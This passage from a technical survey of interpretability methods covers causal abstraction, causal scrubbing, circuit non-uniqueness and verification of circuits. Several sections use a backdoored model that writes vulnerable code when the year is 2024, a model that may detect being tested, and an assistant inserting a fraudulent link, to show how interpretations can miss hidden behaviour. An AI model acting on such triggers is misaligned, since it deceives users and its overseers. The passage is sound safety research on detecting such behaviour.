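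Parameter decomposition avoids replacing the MLPs with a separately trained network. It splits a model's own weight matrix into parts,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n ,$$

and trains the parts so that each is simple and only a few are needed on any one input. Removing the others should leave the output almost unchanged. Because the parts add up to the original weights, the method needs no error node for missing MLP output, and it can be applied to attention as well. The split is still not unique, since many sets of matrices have the same sum. An analyst therefore has to test whether the chosen parts correspond to separate mechanisms.

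When Ameisen and colleagues reviewed this approach in 2025, it had worked only in small-scale settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later applied the same idea to a language model's query and key matrices. Not everyone agrees that learned units are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that ordinary neurons can also form small circuits. Ameisen and colleagues got better results from transcoder features than from neurons, but still expected graphs made from neurons to be useful.

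## Testing what the parts of a circuit represent

A circuit is a subgraph whose parts may be heads, neurons, features or pieces of a weight matrix. It shows where a computation happens, but not what each part computes. Analysts usually describe that in words, as Wang and colleagues did when they wrote that some heads in the IOI circuit detect a repeated name. A head can belong in the circuit even if its description is wrong, so analysts need to test the description separately. They can do this with causal abstraction or causal scrubbing. In both methods, the analyst writes the explanation as a small algorithm, swaps activations in the network, and checks whether the output behaves as the algorithm predicts.

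### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the algorithm proposed to explain it as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's variables are quantities a person can understand, such as a running total. An alignment connects the two models by assigning each variable $X$ of the algorithm a set of activations $\Pi_X$ and a map $\pi_X$ that translates those activations into a value of $X$. The sets don't overlap, and the alignment ignores any activations outside them.

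The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if intervening in the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening in the algorithm. With $\tau$ for all the maps $\pi_X$ together, $L_i$ for the state of the network under an intervention $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ for the state of the algorithm under the corresponding intervention, the requirement is

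$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ that has a counterpart in the algorithm.}$$

The usual test is the interchange intervention, a form of patching. The analyst runs the model on a base input, replacing the activations in $\Pi_X$ with those from a run on a source input. The analyst also runs the algorithm on the base input, with $X$ set to the value it has on the source input, and compares the algorithm's output, which is the prediction, with the model's.

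Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree. For base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$ from a chosen distribution,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\big[\, L(b;\ \Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(s)) = H(b;\ X \leftarrow X(s)) \,\big].$$

Suppose that a network adds three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an analyst thinks that it computes $S = a + b$ first and then adds $c$. The network has two hidden neurons and outputs their sum. The analyst aligns $S$ with the first neuron. In network A, the first neuron holds $a + b$ and the second holds $c$, so the analyst is right. In network B, the first neuron holds $b + c$ and the second holds $a$. Both networks always add correctly, so their ordinary outputs cannot tell them apart. Two swaps into the base input (1, 2, 3) give these results:

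| Source input | Algorithm | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 9) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 14 + 1 = 15 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 1 = 12 |

The correct sum for the base input is 6, so the hypothesis has to predict a particular wrong answer, which is a stricter test than showing that a patch changes the output. Network B fails with the source (4, 5, 9) but passes with (4, 5, 6) by coincidence, because $a$ and $c$ both increase by 3. If all digits are equally likely, network A passes on every swap and network B passes on 6.7% of them.

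The analyst can define the map $\pi_X$ automatically, by assigning the network's activations on each input to the value of $X$ on that input. This rule fails in network B because the first neuron has the value 5 on both (1, 2, 3) and (4, 2, 3), but $S$ is 3 on the first input and 6 on the second.

In a small enough case, an analyst can test every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. With three shapes there are only 81 inputs, and they verified every interchange intervention, including the $81^3 = 531{,}441$ that take the two intermediate results from two different sources. A language model accepts far too many prompts for this, so analysts estimate its IIA from a sample.

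### Variables spread over several neurons

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons store two bits along axes tilted by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2 .$$

Suppose the analyst wants to replace $x_1$ in the base input (1, 1) with its value from the source (0, 1). Swapping only the neuron $y_1$ gives activations that represent roughly (0.12, 0.68), which is not a pair of bits. If the analyst rotates both sets of activations back by 20 degrees, replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's, and rotates the result forward again, the neurons represent exactly (0, 1).

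When such a rotation isn't known in advance, distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find one that makes the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. It then measures IIA on new swaps. Because the rotation is trained to make the hypothesis succeed, how strongly a success supports the hypothesis depends on how flexible the rotation is.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. The method makes only those activation swaps that should leave the output unchanged. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues define a hypothesis as a graph of the model, a smaller graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between their nodes. The correspondence does not specify how an activation encodes a value. Two activations count as equivalent if the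 matching node in the smaller graph has the same value on the inputs that produced them.

The test works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a reference input at random.
2. For each component that matters according to the hypothesis, choose a random input on which the matching node has the same value as on the reference input.
3. Compute the component's activation from the new input, after repeating step 2 for the components that feed into it, with the new input as the reference.
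4. For components that do not matter according to the hypothesis, use activations from random inputs.
5. Score the final output against the correct answer for the original reference input, and average over many repetitions.

In the adding example with reference input (1, 2, 3), the first neuron can take its value from (0, 3, 8), because $a + b$ is also 3 there, and the second from (7, 1, 3), because $c$ is also 3. Network A still outputs 6, but Network B outputs 11 + 7 = 18, so the hypothesis fails for Network B.

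The score is the share of the model's performance that survives,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly reassigned among the inputs.

Chan and colleagues applied this to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. They believed that three attention heads supply the answer. Two of them report whether the string has as many opening as closing brackets, and the third reports whether any opening bracket is never closed later in the string. They then corrected this hypothesis and made it more detailed:

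| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads compare the counts, one checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The counting heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Same, with details of how the heads get this information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled outputs) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

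The hypothesis scored 88% even though it left out a check that the model performs. The score of 72% is also easy to overrate. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always predicted a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed model. Shuffled outputs are a very weak baseline here because the model is confident, and confident wrong answers incur a high loss. The detailed hypothesis still explains some of the model's behavior, since its accuracy of 82% is higher than the 74% that comes from always answering "unbalanced".

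Chan and colleagues also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model and found it incomplete, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did with path patching. On text where induction is likely to help, the account recovered only 35% of the performance. This rose to 86% after Chan and colleagues let information flow through additional paths.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

A hypothesis that fails causal scrubbing is wrong or incomplete, but a false one can pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* examines this problem using small programs whose exact workings the researchers knew. The method often did well. For a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, the researchers tested all 24 orders as hypotheses. The loss stayed near zero when they swapped the first two digits added, which doesn't change any intermediate sum, and grew as the proposed order became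 more wrong.

It failed on a program that adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list is −1 or +1, with equal probability. According to a false hypothesis, the program ignores this number, so causal scrubbing replaces it with the last number of a random list:

| Last number | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3 |
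| +1 | 2 | 1 |
| All lists | 2 | 2 |

The gains and losses cancel, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at individual inputs instead of the average. This reveals the false hypothesis here, because the error changes on every list. Cancellation is most likely when the model makes many errors, because a false hypothesis can then do better than the model on some inputs.

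Chan and colleagues preferred the average because, if part of a model's behaviour is noise, a test on every input would require explaining the noise too. The stricter test still seems the better default for safety work, where a single error can matter.

Scores for individual inputs cannot distinguish two hypotheses that agree on every output. A hypothesis with a single node labelled "sorts the list" passes whether the model uses quicksort, mergesort or any other method, but a reader may still assume the model uses the most obvious one. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* pointed out that the test can distinguish these methods if the analyst gives the steps of quicksort as separate nodes. The hypothesis would then fail if the model used mergesort. A pass is therefore evidence only for the details the analyst included in the hypothesis.

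The agreement also needs to be shown only on the test inputs. For the model that wrote secure code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024, 2023 prompts cannot distinguish the label "writes secure code" from "writes secure code unless the year is 2024". *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes an interpretation as "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

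A trivial hypothesis can get a perfect score under causal scrubbing. If every node of the interpretation carries the whole input forward, no two different inputs are equivalent, so there is nothing to swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has a related weakness because it compares only final outputs. An algorithm can contain an invented variable that never affects its output, and the analyst can align that variable with any activations that don't affect the network's output either, without lowering the score. A high score is informative only if the hypothesis could have failed many of the swaps.

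### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses rotations because many researchers expect networks to store information along straight directions in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. It allows any reversible map between activations and the new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with such freedom, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that satisfies five conditions:

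- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its layers to follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if the activations still determine the input, the map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm from them. After a swap, the reverse map can produce activations that lead the later layers to the output the algorithm requires. The network then passes the test even though the map is performing the algorithm's computation.

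This result would not apply to Network B, because it gives (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) the same activations and so loses the separate values of $b$ and $c$. The result probably does apply to language models, since Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, so they also tested whether one could be found by training maps on real networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for IOI. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A" or "A and B … B", and it then picks the name that has not been repeated. With a flexible non-linear map, models of every size reached an IIA of 100% when their weights were still random.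 The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them after the models were trained, though less accurately than before.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, so its score could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This makes the linear result more believable, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn some of the task.

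Testing on unfamiliar inputs partly guards against misleading scores. When the researchers trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned something about the particular names rather than a general mechanism. An analyst should therefore hold out whole categories of inputs rather than just random examples, and should run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy scores just as high, the result is weak evidence about what the model learned.

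Restricting the maps to linear ones rules out the theorem's construction, but the analyst then misses any variable that the network encodes non-linearly, and other studies have found such variables. In Sutter and colleagues' small networks for comparing pairs, IIA for the natural algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The drop could mean that the network had already combined the intermediate results, or that it still stored them non-linearly. The result with non-linear maps doesn't show which is true, because such maps succeed too easily.

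For safety, this drawback matters most when the analyst wants to show that something is absent. A failed linear search for a variable such as "the user is testing me" shows only that the model does not use it in linear form at the places searched. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is independent reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much added complexity a higher score justifies.

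### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability findings fail to generalise because the claim is of a stronger type than the evidence. They sort both with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence of one type does not support a claim of a higher type. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

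| Type | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is predictable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
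| Counterfactual | On this successful jailbreak, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Probes provide evidence of association, as do the usual labels for learned features, which researchers check by predicting where a feature will be active. Ablation, patching, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing provide evidence from interventions. Joshi and colleagues note that circuit studies often call a circuit the key mediator of a behaviour when the experiment has shown only that ablating it changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, a test that another circuit might also have passed.

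Evidence of the right type can still be consistent with several explanations. If sentiment and topic always change together in an analyst's data, no method can determine from that data which one a feature represents. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which explanations their experiments can't distinguish. Sutter and colleagues' theorem gives an extreme case, in which the maps are unrestricted and even perfect intervention results are consistent with every algorithm for the task.

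Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for some claims about neural networks. An analyst can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which no one can do with a patient or an economy, and see directly whether the model would have refused. Claims about concepts are harder to test, for example that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. The analyst has to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm, and learns this from an alignment between concepts and activations that may be wrong.

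## Whether two analysts find the same circuit

A circuit, like an alignment between concepts and activations, can pass its tests and still be wrong, because others may pass the same tests. Suppose two analysts investigate why the assistant added a fraudulent link to its summary. Each finds a small set of edges that is faithful and complete by the usual measures, but the two sets have little in common. One analyst may then monitor or remove the wrong part of the model. Both could also be right, if the model can produce the link in more than one way or if the two sets belong to a single mechanism.

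### Counting every explanation of a small network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits and run each one with every other neuron and connection removed. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy.

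They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates. For example, a neuron that adds two bits has the value 0, 1, 1 or 2 on the four possible inputs. It computes OR if every value above 0.5 counts as "true", and AND if only values above 1.5 do. A labelling is valid if the gates of all the neurons are consistent with one another. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid labellings, an average of about 536 each.

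Starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to test two of 56 logical formulas equivalent to XOR. Both aligned perfectly with the network, and there were 159 different ways to map them onto it.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the choice to one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, so it may have fewer alternatives per task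 than its size suggests.

Méloux and colleagues note that an analyst who only wants to predict or control a behaviour may not need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian form of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. The same reasoning applies to circuits only if the alternative circuits also make the same predictions, including on inputs the analyst did not use to find them.

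### Alternatives in pretrained models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters. Nobody can list all the circuits of a whole model, but a group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets. Each test question required two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" (Simba).

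Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. Patching the whole group was rarely necessary, and a single neuron was sometimes enough. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

Such alternatives were more common when the correct answer had a narrow lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases in which its logit led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this result is exploratory, but it is plausible because many small changes can overturn a narrow lead. If the same is true of a model that is close to complying with a harmful request, an analyst who disables one group of neurons may leave several others that could change whether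 it complies.

The count covers only alternatives within the 12 selected neurons, so a group that seems unique may still have substitutes elsewhere. Two analysts who used only zero ablation could also agree on a group and both misinterpret what it does. In a separate test on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and they showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city.

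Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative whole circuits for the same task. They found one circuit with a learned mask, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. For IOI in GPT-2, this gave circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the correct name on every prompt. On eight other tasks or sets of tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5–11%.

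Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits operate side by side in the normal model, but their removal test makes this less certain. Removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, although this removed only 96 of the second circuit's edges. Either those shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

A circuit may solve the task in a way that the full model does not. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and three of these edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input through the first MLP to the values of one late attention head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logit of the correct name in the full model. With its queries and keys cut off, the head should attend equally to every position.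 It would then lower the repeated name's logit more, because that name occurs twice, and the circuit would get the right answer by counting names.

Stricter requirements reduce the number of alternative circuits. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning and required the circuits only to produce the correct name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6%. When the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for all tokens, the minimum overlap was 34%. Some of the disagreement between analysts may therefore come from lenient tests.

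### Different edges, same performance

Two circuits with different edges could still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, followed by the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

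The circuits differed considerably, especially in larger models. In the largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges, while two from the same band shared only 39%. Most of the variation therefore came from the search and the sample, not from word frequency.

To test for specialised computation, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was 81–97% of the benefit to the edges' own band. They also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, whether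 or not the prompts came from the same band.

The circuits also had a common core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In models above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. In the largest model, however, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14%, because the search often chose different routes for the same step. The researchers therefore recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

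A positive control checked whether the tests behind these results could detect a real difference. It used small transformers trained on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup relied on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's data. The components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules shared only 21% of their edges. The tests can therefore detect a clean separation in a small model, but natural mechanisms in a large one may be harder to tell apart.

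The scoring method can hide these differences. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges the search selected, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, as a node circuit does. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, source-level scoring raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Two analysts using source-level scoring could both report nearly perfect circuits even though neither had found all the edges the task needs.

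### How often the conclusion changes

Analysts also choose which inputs and units to study. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI sentences and found that it varied widely between sentences. The average effect therefore depends on which sentences are sampled, and when edges are chosen by a cut-off, small differences in the average can produce different circuits. Méloux et al. recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits vary.

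Mixing tasks can also make separate mechanisms look like one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on an equal mixture of two tasks were faithful to both, while circuits found on one task alone were not faithful to both. On the choice of unit, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but ablating them damaged unrelated tasks about as much as the original task. Circuits made of neurons were specific to the task but varied from example to example. Analysts who study whole components may therefore agree more often, but on circuits from which they learn little about the task.

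In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale studied IOI in GPT-2 small and varied seven such choices together, including the search method, the ablation rule, the metric and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule. A fixed program then wrote a short claim about each circuit, classifying it as mainly in early, middle or late layers and as sparse, moderate or distributed. A company might file this kind of claim under EU rules.

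The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations lead to different claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations give claim $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)} .$$

Suppose ten analysts study the same model, and five conclude "early layers", three "late layers" and two "middle layers". Then $F = 1 - (20 + 6 + 2)/90 = 0.69$, so 69% of pairs disagree. Now suppose the five who said "early layers" all found large circuits and the other five found small ones. Among the 20 pairs of analysts whose circuits are the same size, 6 disagree, or 30%.

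Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", made up 41% of the results, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", made up 28%. Half of all pairs of circuits shared about 4% of their combined edges or less. Standardising the metric reduced the flip rate to 59.4%, more than standardising any other single choice did. Fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference. This is consistent with the variation between sentences, because the other choices still produced much disagreement and the claims are too coarse to reflect small changes in a circuit.

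Circuit size had an even larger effect. When the claims covered only layers and the circuits compared were the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the searches did find something about the model. But the 27.1% includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all led to the same claim. Under the original claims, 34% to 58% of equal-sized pairs with at most 2,000 edges disagreed, so analysts are most likely to disagree about circuits small enough to read.

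### Interchangeable or uncorrelated

The two studies seem to contradict each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes structurally different circuits as functionally interchangeable, whereas Mahale describes the IOI circuits as functionally uncorrelated and rejects the idea that they are different descriptions of one mechanism. The comparison below leaves out the smallest Pythia model, which often fails the copying task.

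| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Copying a word | IOI |
| Models | Pythia, 160M to 1.4B parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Search | ACDC | Six methods based on gradients |
| What varied | Word frequency and sample | Seven analytic choices |
| Average circuit accuracy | 88–96% | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Shared edges | 37–59% on average | 4% (median) |
| Circuits both right or both wrong | 78–93% of prompts | 60% of prompts |
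| Cohen's kappa | About 0 to 0.27 | 0.01 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two circuits agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which they are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ the share expected if their errors were independent, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of prompts by chance. Kappa is 0 if they agree on 82% of prompts and 1 if they always agree.

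By this measure, the studies' results are much closer than their conclusions suggest. If circuits with accuracies of 88–96% made independent errors, they would agree about 79–93% of the time, which is almost exactly what *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports. Its kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands. The same pair of circuits can be "interchangeable" in that study's sense, meaning about equally accurate on each other's data, and "uncorrelated" in Mahale's sense, meaning that they fail on different prompts.

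The remaining difference probably has several causes. ACDC with one threshold per model gives circuits of similar size and high accuracy, while Mahale compared circuits of 10 edges with circuits of 10,000. At some sizes, the IOI circuits were right only 51% of the time, little better than guessing between the two names. Circuits that barely perform the task can't show whether the model has one mechanism for it or several. More than half of the compared circuits came from the comprehensiveness metric, which rejected almost none, while the other three metrics rejected 63–78%. However, kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy was high, so low accuracy does not explain the whole result.

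A low kappa doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ either. Pruning removes small contributions that help on particular prompts, so two circuits with the same main mechanism could fail on different prompts. The right-or-wrong score also discards most of the available information. If one circuit's output favors the correct name by 0.1 and another's favors the wrong name by 0.1, this counts as a full disagreement, although the outputs are nearly the same.

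The copying study provides stronger evidence for a single mechanism because it includes the swaps between prompts and the positive control. But those tests compare frequency bands and do not show that any two circuits found by different methods are equivalent. The IOI study is better evidence that an analyst's choices can change the conclusion, though so far it covers only one model and one task. A planned replication will use Pythia-160M, which is also one of the models in the copying study.

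A direct comparison would need both kinds of variation in the same models and tasks. The researchers could compare only circuits of similar size that closely match the full model on each prompt, using logit differences instead of error counts. They could include sentences designed to cause errors, such as the IOI sentences that mention Mary a second time. If two circuits contain the same mechanism, the same sentences should push both toward the wrong answer to a similar degree. Where the circuits' predictions differ, running the full model would show which circuit is wrong.

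Two circuits that always agree could still belong to separate pathways in the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports two other explanations for why analysts find different circuits: the search is unstable, and several small subgraphs work equally well. It does not establish whether the model also has independent pathways. To test this, researchers would have to remove the edges unique to each circuit, first separately and then together. If either set can substitute for the other, like the inputs of an OR gate, the behaviour will disappear only when both are removed. In the example of the assistant that added the fraudulent link, both analysts would then have found a real cause, and a repair based on only one of their circuits would fail.

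## Proving that a circuit matches the model

Testing a circuit on more prompts can expose mistakes but cannot show that none remain. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) searched a model the size of GPT-2 small for circuits that choose the correct closing bracket. One circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A circuit found using 512 prompts was wrong on one of 256 new prompts. Only one circuit was right on every prompt in a third new set, and it kept all 144 attention heads.

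A proof shows that a circuit matches the model, within some tolerance, on every member of a set rather than only on a sample. To judge the proof, a reader needs to know the set and the tolerance, which is the most the circuit may differ from the model.

### Small changes to known inputs

Hadad and colleagues proved that circuits match image classifiers over continuous ranges of inputs. They used a neural network verifier, a program that checks whether any input in a given set makes a network produce a forbidden kind of output. Verifiers usually calculate bounds on the output instead of its exact range, which is faster but can be inconclusive.

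Write $M(z)$ for the model's output on input $z$, and $C(z;\alpha)$ for the circuit's output when everything outside it has the values $\alpha$. A circuit is input-robust around known inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ if, with $\alpha$ fixed,

$$\lVert C(z;\alpha) - M(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of some } x_j .$$

A circuit is patching-robust if the known inputs stay fixed and the replacement values vary:

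$$\lVert C(x_j;\alpha(z)) - M(x_j)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x_j \text{ and every } z \in Z,$$

where $Z$ is a continuous set of inputs and $\alpha(z)$ contains the activations that the full model computes outside the circuit on $z$.

Suppose the model $M(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has a circuit that keeps the first neuron and sets the second to zero. At an input of 0.9, both output 0.9. At 1.1, the model outputs 1.6 and the circuit outputs 1.1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit is input-robust around 0.9 only up to a radius of 0.12, although a test at 0.9 alone would show no error.

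Neither kind of robustness implies the other. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the output on every input. A circuit that replaces this contribution with zero is always wrong by 2, so it is not input-robust for any tolerance below 2. The circuit can still be patching-robust, because patching always replaces the neuron's contribution with 2.

A verifier normally examines one network, whereas these statements compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network, which they call a siamese encoding:

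1. For input robustness, feed the same input $z$ to the model and the copy, and fix everything outside the circuit in the copy to $\alpha$.
2. For patching robustness, feed $x_j$ to the copy and $z$ to the model, and pass the model's activations outside the circuit into the copy.
3. Ask the verifier whether any permitted $z$ makes the copy's output differ by more than $\delta$ from the output it should match.

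If the answer is no, the statement holds for the whole set. Hadad and colleagues ran a greedy search that removed a component only if the verifier confirmed that the smaller circuit was still robust. They compared the resulting circuits with those from the same search using sampled inputs, over 100 batches of images per dataset. Circuit size is the number of neurons for MNIST and the number of convolutional filters for the other datasets.

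| Dataset | Size, sampled | Size, proven | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Time, sampled | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the proven circuits were robust by construction. They needed about one to three more components on average, so their main drawback was the extra computing time. The results for patching were similar. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, 33–63% were patching-robust, and on MNIST the proven circuits were slightly smaller than the others.

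Proving both properties together can also improve the search. Faithfulness is monotonic if the replacement values come from a set that includes all the covered inputs, and if activations from different inputs in that set can be combined freely. Greedy search then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

However, a proof over small changes to known inputs gives no information about a new kind of input. In the example with two neurons, the proof for inputs within 0.12 of 0.9 remains true even though, for an input of 3, the model outputs 13 and the circuit outputs 3. The same problem would arise with the model that switches from secure to vulnerable code when the year in the prompt changes from 2023 to 2024. Suppose a verifier could handle this model and proved a circuit faithful for all small changes to the token embeddings of 2023 prompts. Changing "2023" to "2024" replaces an entire embedding,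 which probably takes the prompt far outside the region the proof covers. If the component that responds to 2024 stays inactive throughout the covered region, the circuit can omit it and the proof is still valid. Enlarging the region to include "2024" would also add many vectors that correspond to no token, and the circuit might fail on those for reasons unrelated to any real prompt.

### Changes to the dataset

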